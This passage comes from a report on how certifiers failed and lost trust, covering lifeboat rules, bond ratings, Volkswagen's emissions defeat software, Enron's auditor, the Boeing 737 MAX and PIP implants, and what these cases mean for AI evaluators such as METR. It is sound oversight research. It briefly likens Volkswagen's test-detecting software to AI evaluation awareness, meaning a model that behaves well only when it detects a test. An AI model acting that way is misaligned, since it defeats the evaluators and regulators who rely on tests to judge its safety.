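The Board had begun to revise the table. After questions in Parliament, it asked three of its senior officers for a longer one on 18 February 1911 and had all their answers within two weeks. Its principal ship surveyor drew up a fourth version, which would have given the *Titanic* about 2,490 lifeboat places, or 1,750 if the Board approved the ship's compartments. In July an advisory committee recommended 24 boats under davits for ships of 45,000 tons. The Board had still not made a decision when the ship sank, fourteen months after the first request. Hansard (1912), the record of parliamentary debates, contains a complaint from May 1912 that the Board had done nothing about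 the committee's advice.

A speaker in the Commons that October called Mersey's findings "a very grave censure" of the Board (Hansard). The Board went on certifying ships, but other governments became less willing to let it set the rules. The New Zealand Herald's *The Titanic Inquiry* (1912) observed in June that the United States had decided to regulate the life-saving equipment of ships bringing passengers to its ports, and that foreign action was already forcing the Board to act.

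In January 1914, thirteen countries signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. It prohibited ships from carrying more people than their lifeboats could hold, a rule that would still work as ships grew. Each country was to accept the others' safety certificates if they met the shared requirements. Britain's Board of Trade could still issue certificates, but it would no longer set the requirements for them alone. The First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned, though some governments adopted parts of it themselves.

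### Bond ratings for pools of mortgages

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Moody's issued its first ratings in 1909, on American railway bonds. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, estimate that Moody's and Standard & Poor's each had about 40% of the market and Fitch about 15%. Since the early 1970s the agencies have charged the issuers whose bonds they rate instead of investors.

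In the years before 2007, banks increasingly asked credit rating agencies to rate a different kind of product. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and divide the income into slices called tranches. Losses fell on the junior tranches first and reached the senior tranche only after the junior ones had nothing left. Banks then pooled tranches with middling ratings and divided them again to make collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, the agencies considered these pools well diversified, believing that if one security failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

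An invented example shows how much depended on this belief. A pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than 10 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1%. But if there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, each mortgage might have a 20% chance of default in a slump and a 3.3% chance otherwise. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still about 5%, but the senior tranche almost always loses money in a slump, so its overall chance of loss rises to about 10%.

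An agency could misjudge this risk even if it assessed every borrower correctly. Rating an ordinary company's bond mainly requires judging whether that company will repay. Rating a pool also requires a good estimate of how many borrowers will default together, and the agencies had little experience of the new loans in a falling market. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* reports that Scott Simon, a manager at the investment firm PIMCO, complained at a conference before the crash that the agencies' methods were too lenient, particularly for new types of mortgage with little or no history. Jeon and Lovo report that Fitch's model in 2007 assumed house prices would keep rising, and would break down if they fell by 2%.

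About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. When house prices fell, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, more than 11,000 of which had been AAA. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the commission.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on credit rating agencies, and that the agencies and the banks had too often let mathematical models replace judgement. It called the agencies' failures "essential cogs" in the financial destruction, though four of its members dissented from the report, as Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

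### When reputation fails to keep a rater honest

The agencies answered accusations of deliberate leniency by saying that they could not afford it, because their business depended on their reputation. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined this defence with a mathematical model. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, builds on the model and sets it out in roughly these steps:

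1. A company wants to sell a new security, which may be good or bad. The agency can tell which it is. Investors can't, and won't buy without a good rating.
2. The agency is either honest, and always reports what it sees, or opportunistic, and reports whatever earns it the most over time. Investors don't know which. The probability they give to its being honest is its reputation.
3. If the agency gives a good rating, the company sells the security and pays a fee. After a bad rating there is no sale and no fee.
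4. Investors who bought the security learn whether it was good. If the agency gave a good rating to a bad security, they know that it is opportunistic and ignore it from then on, so it earns nothing more.

An opportunistic agency with a bad security in front of it compares today's fee with the business it would lose. It inflates the rating if

fee > δ × V

where V is what its future business will be worth next period if it refuses today, and δ is the value today of a dollar it will receive next period.

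Suppose that one in five complex securities is good, the fee for a good rating is $100,000 and δ is 0.8. The agency also earns $10,000 per period from ordinary bonds, as long as investors trust it. If it stays honest, it can expect $30,000 per period, $20,000 of it from complex securities. That future income is worth $120,000 today, more than the fee, so the agency refuses to inflate the rating. Then a boom raises the fee to $400,000. Expected honest income rises to $90,000 per period, but this is worth only $360,000 today, so the agency takes the fee and inflates the rating. Ordinary bonds' share of honest income has fallen from a third to a ninth.

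This example uses invented figures and simplifies the model by fixing the fee, but it illustrates the main result. Mathis and colleagues found that concern for reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Otherwise an opportunistic agency inflates ratings at least some of the time.

They also found that once such an agency's reputation is good enough, it inflates every time. This is surprising, because an agency with a better name seems to have more to lose. But investors pay more for a security when they trust its rating, so a trusted agency can charge a higher fee. It also gains less by being strict. In Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), *Credit Rating and Competition*, an agency that refuses a good rating sees its reputation rise from q to

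q / (1 − x(1 − q))

where x is the chance that an opportunistic agency would have inflated the rating of a bad security. If x is one half, a refusal lifts a reputation of 50% to 67%, but lifts one of 95% only to about 97%. Adding competitors does not solve the problem. Both Lo and Camanho and colleagues found that it generally leads to more inflation, because each agency has less future business to protect.

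The agencies' income before the crash fits the model's condition. Senator Carl Levin said in a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA had risen over eight years. This is weaker evidence, since agencies that sincerely believed house prices would keep rising would have produced the same trend.

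Ratings can become inflated even when every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model issuers who collect several ratings and publish only the best. Issuers gain little from this with a simple bond, because the agencies roughly agree, but honest opinions of a complex product differ more, and the highest is likely to be too high. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, reject the usual explanation. In their model reputation keeps ratings sound, and they blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than the fact that issuers pay for them.

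### Why the agencies kept their market

Levin said in 2010 that trust in the agencies "has been broken", yet they remained very powerful. Regulation explains much of their continued power. American bank regulators began using ratings in 1930, and in 1936 they barred national banks from buying bonds without an adequate grade from at least two rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognised agencies that included Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Rules for money market funds, insurers and, later, banks in many countries then referred to recognised agencies' ratings.

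An issuer therefore needed a rating even if nobody believed it. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (Partnoy, 1999), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy put forward what Jeon and Lovo call the "regulatory license" view, almost a decade before the crash. On this view, agencies mainly sell access to investors whom the law forbids or discourages from buying unrated bonds. Jeon and Lovo describe a test of the idea by Kisgen and Strahan, who studied the smaller agency Dominion Bond Rating Service after the SEC recognised it in 2003. Its ratings then began to affect the interest rates that issuers paid, especially near the lowest grade that many investors are allowed to buy. Recognition had made the ratings more valuable, whether or not they had become more accurate.

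Congress tried to reduce this dependence in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which removed references to ratings from several laws and told federal agencies to remove them from their rules. But it did not change the private contracts and investment guidelines that also require ratings. The SEC had also recognised more rating agencies, ten in all by 2010, but this had little effect on the market. An investor who distrusted all three large agencies still needed their ratings to comply with a contract, so the agencies' market share was a poor measure of whether people trusted them.

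The economist Bo Becker thinks credit ratings have improved slightly since the crisis, and attributes this to the damage to rating agencies' reputations and their legal settlements in the United States. He also argues that large profits give the agencies a reason to be accurate, and that competition would lead to "AAA for everyone". Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, identify trading on a borrower's credit risk as another source of discipline, because the resulting prices give the public a second measure of that risk and make the agency's mistakes easier to see.

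### Volkswagen's two modes of driving

American and European regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory. A driver followed a schedule of speeds while the wheels turned on rollers, and instruments measured nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. Because the schedule was the same every time, regulators could compare cars. It was also public, so manufacturers knew exactly what their cars would have to do.

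Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test but less on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Volkswagen had built its cars to defeat the test, whereas lifeboat rules and bond ratings had failed without any such trick.

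The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, helped uncover Volkswagen's emissions fraud while trying to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits in everyday driving. In 2013 it hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The two Volkswagens exceeded it by roughly 5 to 35 times, although both passed in a California state laboratory.

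The university published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

Official testers missed the software for so long because the laboratory results were accurate for laboratory conditions. In the United States, manufacturers ran most of the certification tests themselves, and the EPA repeated a sample of them under the same conditions. The EPA knew that such software was possible because it had penalised seven makers of truck engines for using it in 1998, but afterwards it concentrated its road tests on trucks. Europe had a more direct warning. In 2011 the European Commission's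 scientists reported that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but officials blamed the gap on an unrealistic test. A European Parliament inquiry later concluded that no authority in the EU had searched for illegal software before the scandal.

The EPA told manufacturers within days of the announcement that it would add tests they could not predict. The EU has required a road test for new car models since September 2017, at first allowing 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Officials had started work on this test in 2011, before the scandal, but the scandal probably made further delay harder to defend. Like the Board of Trade, national authorities in Europe kept the job of certifying but lost some of their independence. Since 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

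### How far the comparison with AI holds

Each certifier had evidence of a problem before the failure became public. The Board of Trade had longer tables on file, investors had criticised the rating methods, and European scientists had measured the exhaust. METR was quicker to admit that its tasks had reached the limit of what they could measure. But it can't make developers wait for a better test, whereas the Board of Trade could have changed the rule shipowners had to follow.

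The Board also had far more time than AI evaluators have. The largest emigrant ship of 1894 was a little over a quarter of the *Titanic*'s size, so the tonnage of the largest ships doubled about every ten years, compared with about four months for METR's time horizons. The Board failed to adopt a revised test within fourteen months. Neither growth rate measures danger, but an AI evaluator that took fourteen months to adopt one would be applying it to models with time horizons about eleven times as long as those at the start of that period.

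An AI system can also change within months of its certification in a way that ships, bonds and engines did not. A ship stayed roughly the same size after its inspection. The risk of a mortgage security changed when house prices fell, but the security was still a claim on the same loans.

The 1914 solution does not transfer easily to AI either. Governments tied lifeboat places to the number of people aboard, so an inspector could count both, however large the ship. No one has found a similar quantity that certifiers could use to determine how much protection a more capable AI model needs. If they choose a convenient substitute, such as the computing power used in training, they may repeat the Board's mistake of regulating by tonnage.

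The rating agencies' survival matters most for proposals to make AI audits compulsory. METR and Apollo have no official licence protecting their position, so buyers and governments could stop listening to them after a serious mistake. A legal requirement would give evaluators more authority over developers, but it could also keep a discredited evaluator in business. The agencies' experience suggests that a regulator should be able to withdraw recognition from one evaluator while companies still have others to use.

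The model of Mathis and colleagues applies less directly to METR, which takes no payment from AI companies. But access to unreleased models can be an incentive similar to a fee, and an evaluator that works only on such models has no other work to rely on, as rating agencies had with ordinary bonds. An evaluator with a broad range of other work would have less to lose by offending a developer.

Of these cases, Volkswagen's is the closest to evaluation awareness. The road testing suggests that certifiers should also check systems in ordinary use, where they have no test to detect. The West Virginia team needed no permission to test the cars on the road, since anyone could get one. Outsiders can study a released AI model in much the same way, but not one that a developer uses only internally.

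Even with full access, AI evaluators would have a harder task than the engineers did. A Volkswagen polluted whenever it ran in its road mode, so a few drives were enough to expose it. If an AI model did something dangerous in one in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator would have to examine about 300,000 typical conversations to have a 95% chance of including an example, and would then have to recognise it.

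## What happened when certifiers depended on the companies they checked?

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from advising the energy company Enron than from auditing it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the Boeing 737 MAX on its behalf. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, certified a French maker of breast implants largely on the basis of documents the maker supplied. All three certifiers missed serious problems or kept quiet about them, but the consequences differed. Andersen collapsed within a year of Enron's bankruptcy. Other regulators had accepted the FAA's judgments almost automatically, and they stopped doing so. TÜV Rheinland went on certifying medical devices while lawsuits over its liability to patients continued for more than a decade.

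### Arthur Andersen's two jobs at Enron

A publicly traded company must have an outside accounting firm check its accounts each year and state whether they give a fair picture. The company pays the auditor, much as bond issuers pay rating agencies. Enron, then the seventh-largest public company in the United States, paid its auditor, Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). About $27 million was for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Andersen also did Enron's internal auditing, the checks a company makes for its own managers. Enron's directors called the combination an "integrated audit" and thought it helped that Andersen could work on complex transactions from the start.

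Many of these transactions moved debts and losses out of Enron's accounts and into partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave such a partnership out of its accounts if outsiders controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital. Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of partnerships, then audited accounts that depended on them. An investigation for Enron's board concluded that Andersen had apparently not fulfilled its professional responsibilities (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). In November 2001 Enron admitted that some partnerships should have been in its accounts all along, and cut its reported profits since 1997 by more than $500 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

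In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Andersen lacked integrity more than ability. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that its staff had many misgivings about Enron's accounting, but voiced them inside the firm and went along with it. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work. Enron's directors said they knew nothing of this. When a senator asked the chairman of their audit committee whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he replied that such auditors "would not last very long".

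### Did investors stop believing Andersen?

On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. This gave researchers a chance to measure trust in a certifier through prices instead of polls. The admission revealed nothing directly about Andersen's other clients, so if their shares fell unusually far, investors might have been giving less weight to their audited accounts. An event study tests this by comparing each share's return with the return that its past relationship to the market would predict. In its usual form,

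abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a and b come from the share's behaviour before the event.

Chaney and Philipich's *Shredded Reputation* (2002) found negative abnormal returns among Andersen's other clients over the three days after the admission. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002) puts the fall at 2% for the 284 large clients studied and 4% for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. The loss averaged $37.1 million per client and totaled about $10.5 billion, though the university presented the average as the whole cost.

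The result became well known, but Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) showed in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* that it might have little to do with trust. Oil prices fell sharply in the same three days, and Andersen's clients were in different industries from those of its large competitors. Suppose energy shares fell by 4% and all others stayed level. If energy companies made up 30% of one auditor's clients and 10% of another's, shares in the first auditor's clients would fall by 1.2% on average and shares in the second's by 0.4%, even if investors trusted both auditors equally. An oil shock could also explain the larger fall among the Houston office's clients, because Houston is the centre of the American oil industry. Nelson and colleagues found little evidence of a loss of reputation around two other Enron-related events.

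Handley-Schachler and Li, in *International effects of the Andersen accounting and auditing scandals*, likewise found no significant effect on Andersen's clients in Britain or the United States, and only a brief one in Australia. The January fall is therefore weak evidence that investors had stopped trusting Andersen's audits.

The evidence for an effect is stronger in March, when the US government charged Andersen with obstructing justice. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006) report in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* that clients' shares fell again. They fell further where Andersen's fees suggested that it was less independent, as one would expect if investors doubted the audits. Chaney and Philipich had found no such link between consulting fees and the January declines.

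But by March investors also had reason to fear that Andersen would not survive. Asthana, Balsam and Krishnan, in *Audit Firm Reputation, Auditor Switches, And Client Stock Price Reactions*, found that when clients left depended on how costly it was to change auditor, and that those with the closest ties to Andersen left later. A client that bought a lot of consulting from Andersen had more to lose if the firm disappeared, however good its audit was. The larger fall among these clients could reflect distrust, the expected cost of switching, or both.

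Evidence from firms that were not about to collapse avoids this problem. *Does the Business Press Inform Investors* (2020) studies the Big 4, the accounting firms that dominate the market now that Andersen is gone. It links bad press about one of these firms to lower share prices for its clients that day, weaker reactions to their reported earnings, and more shareholder votes against reappointing the auditor. Professional users of certificates seem to revise their trust in a certifier, but by less than the early Andersen figures suggested.

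### The end of the firm and the start of a new overseer

The criminal case explains Andersen's complete loss of authority better than any measured fall in trust does. Many clients left in the spring of 2002, a jury convicted the firm that June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had misinstructed the jury, but by then little of the firm remained.

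Accenture, whose paid work for Anthropic raises a similar question about independence, grew out of Andersen's consulting arm but was not part of this collapse. It separated from Andersen through arbitration in 2000 and took its current name in January 2001. Arthur Andersen had meanwhile built a new consulting business.

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely policed one another. Under this system, a competitor reviewed Andersen and gave it a favourable report around the time of the shredding scandal. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron* says the bankruptcy set off a "crisis of confidence" in securities markets, and Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, set their standards and punish them. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting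 to companies they audit. Public companies pay for the board through a compulsory levy, so none of them can cut its funding after an unwelcome inspection. However, companies still pay their own auditors.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA certifies a new type of airliner before airlines can put it into service. Like most aviation regulators, it delegates some of the work to the manufacturer's engineers, who stay on the company's payroll while acting for the agency.

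The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the FAA concentrated on what had changed. One change was software called MCAS, which Boeing added because larger engines had altered the aircraft's handling. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

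The FAA knew that MCAS existed but did not understand how powerful it had become. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces part of the reason to a 2013 Boeing meeting. Staff there planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA agreed. In March 2016, Boeing increased the software's power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. Within hours, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

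Four of these engineers also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a result he called "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA about the test, though Boeing was not legally required to share it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated engineers who replied said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

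The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it partisan. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, had already reached similar conclusions about MCAS. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) said that the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of the software and limited involvement had left it unable to assess Boeing's work independently. Boeing had not updated some of its certification documents after the redesign, and had scattered the description of MCAS across several of them.

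The panel also questioned a calculation in Boeing's safety assessment. For a failure as serious as this one, the probability had to be no higher than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of a fault by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in certain less usual flight conditions at the time. The fault itself could then be as likely as one in 10,000:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

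The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which conditions to test in flight, and that using it here was not standard practice. Without that figure, the software would have had to be a thousand times less likely to fail.

None of this necessarily meant that anyone had broken the certification rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and still ended up with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. In February 2019, after the first crash and a month before the second, a draft FAA review found no failure by Boeing to comply with the rules.

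### The FAA loses its lead

Regulators usually rely heavily on the authority in the country where an aircraft is made, since repeating its work would be slow and expensive. After the second crash, other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA. On 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify action. It grounded the aircraft two days later, when Boeing showed it evidence that the two flights had followed similar paths.

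| Authority | Grounded the 737 MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The FAA had some reason to be cautious about the evidence. Its acting head said that other authorities had no flight data to offer either. But those authorities were willing to act because two crashes of a new aircraft looked alike, and they turned out to be right.

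The longer delay before the aircraft returned to service is better evidence that the FAA lost authority. In April 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and carry out its own wider review. It later sent its own pilots to test the aircraft, and cleared it about ten weeks after the FAA did. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. China's much longer delay is harder to interpret because its relations with the United States were poor at the time.

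Despite its doubts, Europe approved broadly the same repair as the FAA, with some conditions of its own. The repair addressed the reliance on a single sensor, the first safety issue listed in the agency's own review, FAA (2021). Europe now used the FAA's work as one source of evidence instead of accepting the agency's word.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that in a draft survey of staff in the FAA's safety organisation, 43% of respondents thought it delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not believe it would address safety concerns. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Two months later, the committee's chairman urged the FAA to implement the Act "without delay" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

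### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone gel breast implants. Under EU law it needed a certificate from a notified body, as the makers of some AI products will under the AI Act. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body and paid it for the work.

The certificate covered PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file, which named an approved medical silicone. The rules did not require it to cut open finished implants and test the gel. The certifier made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and never inspected the company's business records.

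PIP was filling many of its implants with a much cheaper silicone that nobody had approved for medical use. Its founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from the inspectors. French officials found the gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then 300,000 to 400,000 women around the world had PIP implants. A British expert review concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a significant long-term threat to health.

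A French court sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud, but courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was also responsible. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too and that it had done what the law required. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. However, they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left liability to national law, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany. In France a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and another appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

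A patient could reasonably have taken the certification mark on her implants to mean that someone had checked what was in them, but legally it guaranteed much less. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but this gap would have existed even if it had done its job perfectly.

The EU closed part of the gap with a new regulation on medical devices in 2017. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product. National authorities and the European Commission jointly examine the notified bodies, and their number fell as the checks became stricter. The remaining bodies could not handle all the work in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028.

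TÜV Rheinland passed the new examination and kept its role. As with the rating agencies after 2008, this is weak evidence of trust because the law creates demand for its certificates. No regular survey measured public trust in notified bodies before and after the scandal. The best evidence that they lost authority is that legislators stopped accepting the old kind of inspection.

The AI Act gives notified bodies stronger tools than TÜV Rheinland had to use at PIP. They can run their own tests if they are not satisfied with the developer's, and can demand access to training data and, as a last resort, the trained model. But they will still examine quality systems and technical files, and companies will still choose and pay them. A developer could document one version of a system and sell another, much as PIP did with its silicone. A surprise visit every five years would be a weak defence against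 this, since software can change overnight.

### Did novelty cause these failures?

PIP's fraud needed no new technology. An inspector who compared how much approved silicone the company bought with how many implants it sold would have had reason to suspect fraud. TÜV Rheinland missed it because its inspectors came on days PIP knew about in advance and relied on what PIP chose to show them.

The novelty of Enron's complicated partnerships can explain little of Andersen's decline. Andersen helped to design some of them and understood enough to worry. It had also failed on much simpler accounts. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had inflated its profits partly by overstating how long its trucks would last.

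An older episode suggests that dependence on fees does not always lead to leniency either. When computers were new, many companies spread their cost over ten years. Andersen, then led by Leonard Spacek, decided five years was more realistic. The change lowered its clients' reported profits, but Andersen threatened to give an adverse opinion on the accounts of public companies that refused. It was stricter than its paying clients wanted, even though the technology was unfamiliar. By 2000, Andersen had far more consulting income to lose at Enron.

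Novelty mattered most in the 737 MAX case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA's technical staff should have been told clearly that MCAS was new, because it differed so much from an earlier version on a military tanker. But MCAS's reliance on one sensor was an elementary weakness, and a Boeing engineer with delegated authority had asked about it in 2015. The FAA needed to know what had changed more than it needed a new science of aircraft safety. Because it depended on Boeing for that information, a fairly modest change became dangerous.

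In all three cases, the certifier depended on the company before the capability shift, and in two of them that dependence could have caused the failure without anything new. The cases therefore do not show that a capability shift by itself turns a sound certifier into a bad one. But new technology makes dependence more dangerous, because the company knows more that the certifier does not, and the certifier has fewer specific questions to ask under existing rules.

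### Can a certifier be expert without being close?

People who defend close ties between certifiers and industry argue that nobody else has the necessary knowledge, and evidence from aviation partly supports them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described delegation as common practice worldwide and a source of expertise that regulators need. It said that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. Some engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. If the agency had taken back all the work, these engineers might have approved MCAS without understanding it any better.

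The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In 2019, it stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In 2025, it let Boeing resume some of this work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

Certifiers who worked closely with a company did not always share what they knew with the people who needed it. Andersen's accountants worked inside Enron every day, but Enron's directors said they never heard the accountants' concerns. The Boeing engineers who did certification work on the FAA's behalf understood MCAS better than the agency did, and some withheld important facts from it. In both cases the experts had reasons to keep what they knew inside Andersen or Boeing, so adding more experts on the same terms would not have helped much.

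The review panel's work shows what outsiders can find. Its FAA members had played no part in certifying the aircraft, and most of the others came from foreign regulators. The panel met for four weeks, including two on Boeing's certification records, and found weaknesses that remained after a five-year certification programme. It had an advantage over the original certifiers, because it knew from two crashes where to look. It also depended on Boeing's cooperation and lacked the expertise to judge whether maintenance training was adequate.

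To build expertise, certifiers therefore seem to need access to a company more than they need to depend on it. An embedded evaluator such as METR can learn a lot by working inside an AI company, but the public benefits only if the evaluator can report what it learns without losing its funding, its access or its staff's future jobs. Regulators can reduce these pressures by paying examiners from a common fund, moving them between companies and protecting employees who speak to them.

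Even an overseer designed to remove these pressures cannot remove them altogether. The law that created the accounting board allows only two of its five members to be, or to have been, certified public accountants, so that the profession can't dominate it. But the board's inspectors still needed to understand audits, and the large firms wanted to hire people who understood inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former board staff, some of whom had moved to KPMG or hoped to, gave the Big 4 firm confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

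## How have public bodies lost trust over new risks, and regained it?

Andersen and TÜV Rheinland took money from the companies they checked, but a public body can lose trust without such payments if it claims to know more about a new risk than scientists do. British ministers did this when they reassured the public about beef, and the scandal led to a new food regulator. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lost the trust of many Republicans during the Covid-19 pandemic and of most Democrats after a change of government. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima disaster, yet people remained wary of restarting reactors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, gained authority by holding back a drug that other countries had approved.

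### Ten years of reassurance about beef

In November 1986, British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. In 1989, a committee led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong.

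Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. By then the government had banned cattle brains and spinal cords from human food, so its claim that beef was safe depended on slaughterhouses removing them properly, which many failed to do.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new brain disease in ten young people. The EU banned exports of British beef a week later. The human disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

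In October 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. But officials had been so anxious to prevent a panic that they treated Southwood's provisional opinion as settled science, and in 1996 the public felt betrayed. Phillips described the aim of this approach as "sedation". Hansard (2001) records an MP's complaint that ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health, and had not told the public.

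In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the scientific misjudgement was a failure of ability. It was forgivable, since a reasonable estimate can turn out to be wrong. Ministers damaged their reputation for integrity by leaving out the scientists' uncertainty. If they had said all along that scientists thought infection unlikely but could not rule it out, Dorrell's announcement would still have been terrible news, but it would not have contradicted what ministers had told the public.

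### Did the Food Standards Agency restore trust?

The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers. In April 2000 the government moved food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency. According to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003), the agency operates at arm's length from ministers and can publish advice without their agreement. When Phillips reported, the agency's chairman, John Krebs, promised that it would never withhold vital information about food safety. He added that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", according to the trade news site Just Food.

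The agency has asked the public about itself ever since.

| Date | Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | View the agency positively | People told about the agency | 52% |
| Published February 2002 | Trust it | People who had heard of it | about 80% |
| December 2009 | Trust it, on a scale of 1 to 7 | People who had heard of it | 44% |
| March 2010 | Trust it, on a scale of 1 to 7 | People who had heard of it | 50% |
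| March 2010 | Confident in its role in protecting health | All adults | 63% |
| November 2019 | Trust it to do its job | People who had heard of it | 73% |
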